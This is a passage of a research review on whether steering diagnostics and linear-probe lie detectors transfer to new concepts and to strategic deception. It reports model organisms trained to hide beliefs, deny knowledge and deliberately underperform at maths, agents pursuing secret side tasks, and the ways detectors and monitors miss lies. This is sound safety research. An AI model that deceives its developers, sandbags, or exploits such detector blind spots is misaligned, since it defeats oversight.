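Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If 60% of texts were under-steered, a classifier that always predicted "under-steered" would be right 60% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.75 for that class and zero for the other two, so its macro-F1 would be 0.25.

| Steering vector and model | Known concepts | Held-out concepts | Held-out, from vector length and strength alone |
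|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Difference in means, Gemma-2-2B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Probe, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Probe, Gemma-2-2B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Probe, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

For predicting difference-in-means steering, macro-F1 falls from about 0.80 on known concepts to between 0.69 and 0.72 on new ones. Probe-based steering is harder to predict even on known concepts, but its score falls less on new ones, by 3 to 6 points.

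The last column is the baseline. A predictor can do fairly well without using the activations, because very weak steering nearly always under-steers and very strong steering nearly always over-steers. Using the activations adds 8 to 17 points on new concepts. SteerBoost is best at detecting over-steered texts, catching 87% to 93% of them. It mistakes 20% to 37% of successes for under-steering.

Macro-F1 therefore measures something different from Billa's correlation. SteerBoost's correct predictions may mostly reflect where a text lies in the range of strengths, which is useful for choosing a strength. In Fan and colleagues' search experiment, trying the 20 strengths that SteerBoost ranked highest found about 98% of the successes that an exhaustive search found, while generating 11% as many tokens, and it worked almost as well on new concepts. To learn which concepts will steer at all, a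 researcher would need to compare predicted and actual success rates for each concept. That comparison would have only 30 points, one per held-out concept, even though each concept contributes 2,250 difference-in-means texts per model. A correlation of 0.8 over 30 concepts has a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.90.

### Why the drop is small

The drop occurs partly because the trees memorize known concepts. Each concept has its own steering vector, and the trees can probably identify the concept from the vector's length and reuse the strengths that suited it on other prompts. On Llama-3.2-3B, length and strength alone score 0.78 on known concepts, almost as much as the full predictor, but only 0.64 on new ones.

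Measurements of how the activations move relative to the steering vector generalize much better to new concepts. On these concepts, a version of SteerBoost with only these inputs lost 2 to 4 points for difference-in-means steering, and it beat the full predictor in four of the six settings. A simple classifier trained on the raw activations lost 9 to 13 points. Raw activations carry the content of the concept, so a classifier can learn to recognize successful steering for emojis in a way that doesn't help with sarcasm. This seems to me the most useful result for anyone designing a diagnostic.

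The random draw also makes the 30 held-out concepts exchangeable with the other 120, so the result applies to the whole list and to other concepts that someone might have added to it. Few other tests support this generalization. But the list contains many closely related concepts, such as answering in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, writing exactly three or exactly five bullet points, and taking the persona of a teacher or a tutor. When one of a pair is held out, the other is among the training concepts 82% of the time. Holding out every persona or every language at once would be a harder test, and closer to what a user with a new kind of concept faces.

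In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) predicted the quality of steered text for nine concepts, including London, anger and weddings. Their predictor used the model's uncertainty about its next token and how far steering moved its predictions towards the concept's vocabulary. On held-out runs, it explained 47% or 54% of the variance, depending on which language model graded the text. The training and test sets shared no runs, but they could include different runs of the same concept. With 128 runs per concept and a 70/30 split by run, about 90 runs of each concept would be available for training, so the figures would be comparable to Fan and colleagues' scores on known concepts, not new ones. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that testing only nine concepts limits their conclusions.

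### What the list leaves out

Fan and colleagues wrote their own list of concepts because they found Wu and colleagues' 500 SAE-derived concepts too specific. They wanted to try every concept on every prompt, and a concept such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems" fits few prompts. They deliberately kept some concepts that looked impossible to steer. This avoids the bias of picking only concepts that steer well, though mixing easy and impossible cases also widens the spread of results.

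The concepts closest to safety are an explicit warning, a framing around risk, and the persona of a careful doctor. A judge can recognise all three from the text alone, but to recognise deception, a judge would also have to know what the model believed. None of the 150 concepts requires that, so the held-out score doesn't measure how well SteerBoost would work on deception. The ten-point drop between one set of formats and personas and another also doesn't indicate how much further the score would fall on deception.

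### Behaviours from model-written questions

Other studies used behaviours more obviously relevant to safety. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, with each set covering one behaviour or attitude. Some sets concern power-seeking, survival instinct or a willingness to use social engineering, and others concern religion, music or personality. The questions come from a collection that a language model wrote.

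Each question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. The researchers averaged the difference between the two answers' activations over 250 questions to get the steering vector. They judged the vector by how much steering raised the matching answer's score relative to the other's on 500 further questions. Steering had the opposite effect on 3% of questions for one behaviour and 50% for another.

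Two diagnostics predicted which behaviours would steer well. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector, so it is 1 if all the differences point the same way. Separability measures how well the two groups of activations come apart along the steering direction:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(v⁺ + v⁻))

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the groups' means along that direction, and v⁺ and v⁻ are their variances. Behaviours with high values on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

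Braun (2025) describes the rank correlations as statistically significant in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments. With 36 behaviours, any correlation above about 0.33 is significant by the usual test. A significant correlation may still be weak, since a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.59. Even a correlation of 0.70 would have an interval from 0.48 to 0.84.

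Agreement and effect size are also linked partly through the length of the steering vector. Differences that point in various directions partly cancel when averaged, which leaves a shorter vector. If the individual differences all have the same length, directional agreement is exactly the steering vector's length divided by theirs. Braun found that the typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least, which implies agreement of roughly 0.5 and below 0.25, respectively. Most of the experiments added the vector at its natural length, so behaviours with high agreement were also steered more strongly. This would make their effects larger even if their directions were no better. It explains less well why fewer questions moved the wrong way, since a longer vector doesn't correct a bad direction. Scaling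 all the vectors to one length would separate the effect of length from that of direction.

The 36 behaviours, out of 154 in the collection, aren't a random sample. Braun took them from an earlier study by Tan and colleagues, which had already found that steering worked on some and not on others. Five of the 36 concern a model's awareness of itself, three concern coordination with other AI systems or copies, and three concern religions, so there are fewer than 36 independent cases. Still, the ranking of behaviours seems fairly reliable. Braun built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, and although the vectors often pointed in quite different directions, many pairs of prompt types ranked the behaviours similarly, with correlations above 0.8. But all the tests used one question format, so they don't show whether the ranking would hold in ordinary conversation.

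### Stronger numbers and a null result

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended this work to six models and 38 datasets (26 on personas, five on truthfulness and seven on safety). The best diagnostic was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the two groups' average activations divided by the total variance within the groups. Its Pearson correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models, and its rank correlation from 0.62 to 0.79.

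Each point in these correlations is one dataset at one layer, as with Billa's 130 points from five families. After removing average differences between layers, Bhattarai and Alhanai still found a Pearson correlation of 0.74 across all the models. Treating the 38 datasets as the sample gives a rough interval of 0.55 to 0.86. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability as the slope of the answer scores against the steering multiplier. That slope has the same mechanical link to vector length unless the vectors are scaled first.

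They also report a weaker diagnostic, intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent directions the differences between activations occupy. It correlated positively with steerability on the truthfulness and safety datasets but negatively on the persona datasets. Someone who had validated it only on personas would have wrongly expected high values to mean low steerability on safety. The signal-to-noise ratio showed no such reversal, which is encouraging, though seven safety datasets are very few. A correlation of 0.8 over seven cases has a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.97. The datasets are also multiple-choice tests, and a model that picks the safe option may not act safely.

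*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no clear correlation between steering quality and the distance between the average activations for positive and negative examples. The Pearson correlation was −0.045 (interval −0.32 to 0.24), and the rank correlation was −0.122. The Pearson interval excludes correlations near 0.7 or 0.8.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other. A raw distance ignores how widely each group scatters, so a large gap between two very diffuse groups may mean little. One study also measured success differently, by how strongly the steered text expressed the trait. A behaviour the model shows anyway would score well on that measure even if steering did nothing. But both diagnostics are reasonable ways to measure "separation", so someone who knew only that well-separated concepts steer better would not know which to trust.

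### Features sampled from a dictionary

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) came closest to random sampling. Duan removed SAE features that were almost never or almost always active, then drew 300 of the remaining features for each of four models, GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The criteria concern the side effects of steering with a feature. Stability is how consistently steering changes the model's token scores across passages, and the collateral count is the number of features at a later layer that change by more than a set amount.

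The diagnostics, which need no steering, include how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features, how often it is active alongside them, and how strongly its direction would change the token scores if it went straight to the output. Duan combined them in a regression, fitted it to four fifths of the features and used it to predict the remaining fifth. This was repeated until every feature had been predicted. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.40 to 0.59 for stability and 0.38 to 0.63 for the collateral count, depending on the model. With 300 features, these figures are uncertain by at most about 0.1 either way.

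No single diagnostic did as well, and the best one varied by model, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.47. Duan also checked whether the diagnostics just detect features with larger effects, by removing the part of stability that effect size and natural activation could explain. The predictions still held in three of the models but not in Gemma-2-2B.

Duan tested whether such correlations are useful in practice by ranking features that the regression had not seen, then steering with the predicted best and worst on new passages, in groups of 25 to 32 features. In GPT-2-small, the predicted best were more stable (0.61 against 0.54) and had fewer side effects relative to the size of their effect. In Pythia-70M they did better only on stability, and in Llama-3.1-8B only on side effects. In Gemma-2-2B their side effects were about 4% lower, but they were also less stable, a difference that could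 be due to chance.

Random sampling makes the 300 features representative of the dictionary, minus the ones Duan removed, but not of the concepts anyone wants to steer. A dictionary may split one concept over many features or lack it. Duan also measured activity on Wikipedia text, where a feature for deceiving a user might well be active so rarely that Duan removed it.

### A different criterion, selectivity

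Side effects matter because a diagnostic can be right about the target concept and miss effects on everything else. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with only four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and topic (news, science, fantasy or other). A grammar generated the sentences, so they could label every concept perfectly. They trained SAEs on the activations of two small models and scored disentanglement, or how cleanly the features separated the concepts. The scores were high because most features responded to only one concept.

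From those scores, one would expect steering with a feature to change only its own concept. Mueller and colleagues measured selectivity as the effect on the target divided by the sum of the effects on the values of all other concepts. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.62. Each target has seven to nine of these other values, so a feature that moved everything equally would score 0.11 to 0.14. At 0.25, steering moves its target about twice as much as a typical unrelated value, which is still far from selective.

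This is a counterexample to the assumption that a good score on a correlational measure guarantees selective steering. One clear counterexample is enough to refute that assumption, however the researchers chose it. The result isn't a correlation over concepts, and four concepts would be too few for one. It also can't show how often the assumption fails, and Mueller and colleagues say larger benchmarks are better suited to measuring that.

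### Whether the way of choosing concepts changes the result

The next table sets these results beside Billa's.

| Concept sample | Criterion | Reported association |
|---|---|---|
| 24 word pairs, chosen by the researcher | Change in one word's probability | Spearman 0.86 |
| 38 question sets, 26 of them model-written | Shift between two answers | Pearson 0.69 to 0.82 |
| 150 concepts, listed by the researchers | Class of each steered text | Macro-F1 0.65 to 0.72 on new concepts |
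| 300 features per model, sampled from a dictionary | Stability and side effects | Spearman 0.38 to 0.63 |

If we exclude the macro-F1, which isn't a correlation, the association weakens as researchers have less control over the sample. The contrast is even sharper for single diagnostics, since Duan's best ones reached only 0.35 to 0.47. We would expect this pattern if choosing concepts by hand inflates correlations. Wang and colleagues' comparison of 90 SAEs also found a modest association, but for whole SAEs.

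But the trend in the table could come entirely from other differences between the studies. Every row uses a different criterion. Raising the probability of one word is a narrow outcome that A_lin measures almost directly, whereas side effects depend on everything the later layers do, so they may be harder to predict for any sample of concepts. The unit of analysis also differs: a point is a concept for Billa, a dataset at one layer for Bhattarai and Alhanai, a feature for Duan, and an individual text for Fan and colleagues. The spread of the diagnostic scores surely differs too, and none of the studies reports the reliability of its criterion in a form that would allow a correction for noise.

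A direct test would keep the model, the diagnostic and the criterion the same and change only the sample of concepts. Much of the material already exists, because Fan and colleagues have steered a version of Gemma-2-2B towards their 150 concepts using the recipe that Wu and colleagues developed for their 500. A team could compute the signal-to-noise ratio for both lists, have one judge grade all the steered texts, and compare the two correlations along with the spread of scores in each list. It could then add a third list of behaviours that a safety team worries about.

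## Transfer to a safety-critical concept: the evidence from deception detectors

None of the steering studies tested deception, but researchers who build lie detectors face much the same problem. They train a detector on lies that are easy to produce, such as false statements about animals, and hope it will also catch a model hiding a goal from its developers. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested detectors on kinds of lies that were absent from the training data. Most found that a detector with nearly perfect accuracy on familiar kinds could perform close to chance on unfamiliar ones, although one recent study reports much better results.

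### Training a probe to detect lies

The usual recipe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, set it out step by step:

1. Write two system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one.
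2. After each prompt, insert the same factual statement as the model's reply, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal.
3. Record the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. Stopping at "The blue whale is the" keeps the probe from learning whether the statement is true.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from the activations which prompt the model had received.

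The model never composes a lie in this procedure. The probe learns whatever distinguishes activations under an instruction to deceive from activations under an instruction to be honest, and researchers hope the same difference appears when a model lies without being told to. To score a new reply, they average the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

AUROC, here the chance that a random lie scores above a random honest reply, depends only on how the scores rank the replies. Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm:

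balanced accuracy = ½ (share of lies flagged + share of honest replies not flagged)

A detector that flags 60% of lies and 2% of honest replies has a balanced accuracy of 0.79, while guessing gives 0.5. Nobody has a supply of real lies for setting the threshold, so researchers often set it so that the detector flags 1% of a model's answers to ordinary instructions.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss every lie at the threshold used to flag them. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained an instruction-pair probe on Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on cases where the model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The AUROC was 0.94 because the probe scored the lies above most of the honest replies, but all 139 lies scored below the usual threshold, so none were flagged.

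A mistake in setting the threshold also affected one of the best-known results in the field. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, working at the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce this only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The published method averages the scores within each reply and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those averages. The code instead takes the 99th percentile of the individual token scores, pooled across all replies. With the threshold set as the paper describes, the detection rate on the role-playing dataset fell to 73.2%, although the probe and its ranking of the replies had not changed.

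### Prompted lies on 31 models

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- The chain-of-thought judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the written reasoning and the answer and rates its confidence that the model lied.
- The Apollo probe is the instruction-pair probe described above.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and reads the activations at the "yes" or "no".
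- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie, and uses the log-probabilities of the two answers.

The researchers tested 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They asked the questions again under one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying, through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 for the unrelated-questions classifier to 0.71 for the judge.

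Most of the trend towards lies being easier to detect in more capable models is a difference between weak models and the rest. We recomputed the correlations from Cooney and colleagues' per-model scores, using only the 18 models with an index of 30 or more. They range from −0.24 for the unrelated-questions classifier to 0.42 for the judge, and with so few models, chance alone often produces values of that size. The judge's correlation is also partly due to its low scores, 0.53 to 0.60, on Llama-3.3-70B and two Gemma 3 models. These models don't write out their reasoning before answering, so the judge had much less to read.

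### Models trained to lie

A prompted lie is a poor substitute for a lie that comes from a model's own training. Safety researchers therefore build "model organisms", which are models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might have learned to say so automatically, or might have come to believe it. In either case it isn't lying, so a detector is correct not to flag it.

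They therefore trained 13 new organisms on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some invent academic citations, some treat the user as female (or male) while denying that they know the user's gender, and some deliberately do badly at maths when the question is in English. For each behaviour, they wrote a prompt describing it, collected replies generated with that prompt, then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on lightly edited versions of the replies. The models state the hidden belief in their reasoning but deny it in their answers.

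To check that the belief went beyond the training examples, the team gave the gender models new tasks in which the belief mattered but was not mentioned, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective changes with the speaker's gender. The models' answers reflected the trained belief in 60% of cases for one Qwen model and 78% for the other. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

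The next table gives the median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A better threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy, especially for the Apollo probe, but not all of it, because an AUROC of 0.75 means the detector scores an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie one time in four. The researchers retrained every detector on each organism's own activations, so the drop doesn't come from moving a probe between models.

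The drop in performance could come from the fine-tuning or from the type of lie. To test this, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender prompts to an ordinary Qwen model without fine-tuning. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still had balanced accuracy at or near chance, so they failed on this type of lie even when it was only prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop. However, this comparison covers only one behaviour on one base model, and results might differ for the other model organisms.

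The chain-of-thought judge did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because it reads the model's reasoning, and the researchers had discarded every reply whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity that no choice of method would entirely remove, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore include only liars that someone has already caught. If lies that are detectable in one way also tend to be detectable in others, all the scores in the table are too high for lies that are better hidden.

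### Seven kinds of lie in one benchmark

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) was an earlier attempt to test detectors on many kinds of lie. According to Al Zami and colleagues, it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, in seven datasets. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on four of these datasets. The table gives AUROC at about two thirds of the model's depth. The first column is for a logistic probe trained on other lies, and the second is for one trained on half of the same dataset.

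| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Misstating its own identity, on instruction | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows a hazardous answer | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The columns differ in more than training data, because the second probe reads the activations after a follow-up question. Still, the activations contain enough information to separate the lies from the honest replies, and a probe trained on other data doesn't use it. A score of 0.13 is much worse than guessing. Reversing the probe's output would raise the score to 0.87, but a user would need labelled lies of that kind to know to reverse it.

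The wording of the replies explains some of these strange results. On Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies in the last category denied knowledge, whereas most of the honest replies claimed it. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.92 without using the activations. They then compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Their instruction-pair probe, which had scored 0.94 on the full set, fell to 0.78. The best random direction reached 0.73 on the same replies, presumably because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions. The evidence that the probe detects lying is therefore its margin of 0.05 over that direction, rather than its much larger margin over chance on the full set.

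Some of the labels are doubtful as well. Cooney and colleagues had another model review the dataset of multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, and that model disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. If every disagreement were a labelling error, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.77 on this dataset. Poor transfer to the dataset is therefore weaker evidence against a detector than it seems.

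Cadenza Labs' 2026 competition, *Aletheia's Quest*, showed how much the choice of test set matters. The *aletheia retrospective* by EleutherAI, one of the entrants, reports that one of the organisers' baseline detectors, a language model acting as judge, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the first validation set and 0.56 on the second. A team that had seen only the first set could reasonably have thought the problem was solved. EleutherAI also tested five linear probes on a wider collection of lies, and each one ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

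### Whether broader training repairs transfer

If a probe fails because its training lies were too similar, whether more varied lies help depends on what varies. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from truths about science. But every lie in the study came from the same role-play prompt and every honest answer from a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt. Adding topics to the training set would not rule this out, just as adding capital cities to a concept sample that already contains twenty would not show whether a result holds for other kinds of concept.

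Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions used to create the training pairs, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of token. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores, and none of the other three factors accounted for more than 3%. On ten sets of lies from other sources, the standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative instruction gave 0.721. Choosing a different instruction for each set, such as one about lying under pressure, raised the average to 0.797. This last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each instruction by its score on the test data. Probes trained on a test set's own kind of lie scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.

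Training on several kinds of lie at once has had mixed results. In the Llama experiments by Al Zami and colleagues, probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. Training on every dataset except the one being tested raised the second figure to 0.850, closing a little under half the gap.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found less benefit. They collected about 200,000 labelled replies in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. Training on half the kinds of lie raised AUROC on those kinds from 0.60 to 0.95, but AUROC on the other half was 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Combining more datasets didn't help. Transfer worked best between lies that looked alike. For instance, a detector trained on models that falsely denied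 being able to read pictures made of text characters also caught models that played chess badly on purpose.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. Its training set has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including games of deception, pressure to lie and false reports about the use of software tools. In nearly all of them, the fact that the model contradicts is either in the conversation or common knowledge, so the labels don't depend on guessing what a particular model believes. Most of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The best probes read activations from many tokens and from six layers instead of one.

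These probes detected AI agents secretly working on a forbidden side task with an AUROC of up to 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. They were also good at detecting hidden goals, which a reader can't infer from the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on eight model organisms, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. AUROC was 90.4% to 99.7% on five of the eight, 81% and 83% on the two gender models, and 63% on the model that underperforms at maths. The earlier detectors, tested on mostly the same models, had median AUROCs of 62% to 75%.

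The breadth of the training data may not explain the probes' scores. A baseline that asked the model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", did about as well. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the most flexible probe. The baseline uses none of the 163,016 transcripts, so their variety can't explain its score. The questions or the selection of replies probably made these lies easier to detect than those in the earlier tests. For example, the study kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning.

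The researchers also measured the value of more data. Detection of the side tasks kept improving up to the full training set, with no sign of levelling off. But the smaller training sets contained fewer transcripts from each of the same 28 families, so the experiment shows that more examples help when the variety is fixed. To find out whether variety helps, someone would have to hold the number of transcripts constant, vary the number of families, and test on families left out of training.

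Some evidence also favors giving the detector less information. Fan and colleagues found that a steering predictor using raw activations lost more accuracy on new concepts than one using a few relative measurements, and lie detectors seem to behave similarly. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), probes with more access to a model's internals generally did better on unseen lies but lost more relative to their scores on familiar ones. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) limited a probe to a few of the main directions of variation in the activations, choosing those that a language model judged relevant to deception in general. This closed 78% of the gap to a best-case probe on false reports about insider trading, but only 25% on deliberate underperformance.

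Remedies that work on one model don't always work on another. Al Zami and colleagues built a detector from role-played honest and deceptive characters. It transferred much better than ordinary probes on three models but worse on the fourth, a Qwen model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports reasonable transfer between datasets on Llama, but on Qwen a detector that caught 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful replies. If one reply in a hundred were a lie, about 97% of the replies that detector flagged would be truthful.

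### How far the comparison with steering diagnostics goes

These studies test whether a detector for one concept works on new kinds of lie, while a validation like Billa's tests whether a diagnostic ranks different concepts correctly. The ranking could be correct even where a detector fails on new lies. If steering worked half as well on every safety concept as the diagnostic predicted, the correlation between predicted and actual results across those concepts could still be perfect. No deception study has measured such a correlation.

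The failures may also have different causes. A trained probe can pick up the wording of its training examples, as many of these did. Billa's A_lin isn't trained, so it can't fail that way, but it depends on the concept having a single-word answer. Probes that detect a concept well often steer badly, so detection results, good or bad, are weak evidence about steering.

A team choosing among the three detectors in the table of trained liars would probably have picked the unrelated-questions classifier, which had the highest AUROC on prompted lies. On trained lies it came last, and the Did-You-Lie probe, which had been the weakest on prompted lies, came first or tied for first. A reversal among three detectors is only an anecdote, but it is the closest parallel to how a team would use a diagnostic, which is to choose between options based on convenient cases. The results from Natarajan and colleagues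 suggest another reason why convenient scores may not help. Their probes scored 0.993 or more on nearly every kind of lie they were trained on, and scores that vary so little can't be used to predict which kinds will be hard to detect from outside.

### No confirmed cases to test against

Researchers arranged the lies in all of these studies. Safety researchers worry most about a capable model that deliberately misleads its developers to achieve something they didn't intend. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field has no examples of this that anyone can label with confidence. The criterion is therefore missing, because there are no labeled cases against which to check a detector's results for this kind of deception.

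One difficulty is that a model can deceive without intending to. A stick insect deceives birds without planning to, and the same may be true of a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. To tell these two kinds of deception apart in a model, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its listener and see whether its behaviour changes too. Smith and colleagues see no reason to assume that the two kinds produce similar activations, so success in detecting one is weak evidence that a detector will work on the other.

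Most test cases rely on role-play, which causes a further problem. One benchmark tells the model that it is a secret service agent whose facility may have had a breach, and has the President ask whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but wrote the reply as a scene from a novel, including a description of the agent's posture. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, though an author who writes a lying character isn't lying. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, one of its most common guesses was an AI safety researcher.

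A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and had great difficulty getting it to contradict this. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, it gave up the role much more easily. In the first case, a researcher who labelled Gemini's claim to be Qwen as a lie would probably be wrong, and the label would count against a detector that classified the claim as honest.

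Even for ordinary lies, labels are less certain than the scores suggest. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a language model reviewed the cases. The maths model in *Telling FIBS* is harder to label. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it doesn't believe it has a hidden goal when someone just asks about one, and their probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Yet on 94% of new maths questions, the same kind of model reasoned openly about underperforming. Both findings could be true if the belief is active only while the model is doing maths. But then we would need an independent way to find out what the model believed at the time to tell whether the 63% reflects a bad detector or bad labels.

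Labelling cases from the model's written reasoning solves part of the problem, since a stated plan to deceive is fairly clear evidence of intent. But every lie labelled this way comes with a written plan, so a detector could succeed by recognising plans and still miss a model that doesn't write them down. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead drop intent and ask only whether the model said something it believed to be false. That makes labelling easier, but it excludes deception without a false statement, such as omissions and slanted reports. EleutherAI expects these to matter more as agents take on longer tasks, and they are harder to label.

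Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic ones, though they don't claim that the detectors will fail. A developer would want evidence from such a test before pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will help auditors decide where to look, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as a 95% probability that a model has no hidden goal. For the weak hope, a team can test a detector against harmful behaviour, by staging sabotage and checking whether the detector responds. The strong hope requires a way to establish what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues suggest contests in which one team builds models that lie and another tries to catch them, but the first team would still have to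 prove that its models were lying.

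## Whether a diagnostic keeps its meaning in a larger model

A diagnostic can rank concepts correctly in two models even though the same score means different things in each. An A_lin of 0.1 might be enough for steering to work in a model with two billion parameters, but too low or higher than necessary in one with seventy billion. Test developers face the same problem when two groups take one test. They check whether a score reflects the same level of ability in both groups (measurement invariance) and whether it predicts different outcomes for each (differential prediction).

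### Measurement invariance

In a simple model of a test, a person's score is

x = τ + λθ + e

where θ is the person's ability, λ is how strongly the score responds to ability, τ is the average score of someone whose θ is zero, and e is random error. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes three levels of invariance. Configural invariance requires the same items to measure the ability in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal values of λ, so that a given difference in ability changes the score by the same amount. Scalar invariance adds equal values of τ. Without it, a researcher can't safely compare scores between groups or use one pass mark for both.

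Differences in tokenization caused two problems for A_lin in Billa's experiments. The word "mammal" is a single token in Gemma-2-2B but several in the Pythia models, so Billa had to drop mammal/bird, one of the pairs that steer best on Gemma. Mistral-7B splits a digit into a space marker and the digit, so Billa had to change the code to read the digit.

Even when the items match, the output matrix may fit the earlier layers of some models better than those of others. Billa also trained a correction for this mismatch, called a tuned lens, which raised the geography score at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B from 0.26 to 0.70. The activations didn't change, so a low A_lin can partly reflect a poor readout. The correction also removed an odd drop in the scores at the last layer on Qwen and Pythia, but not on Gemma. A mismatch that varies between models would change τ or λ.

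Failures of invariance matter in real tests. *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) examined SAT mathematics scores at 176 colleges and universities. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than White students with the same underlying ability. Culpepper and colleagues think this gap may partly explain why the scores predict different college grades for the two groups.

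### A regression for two models

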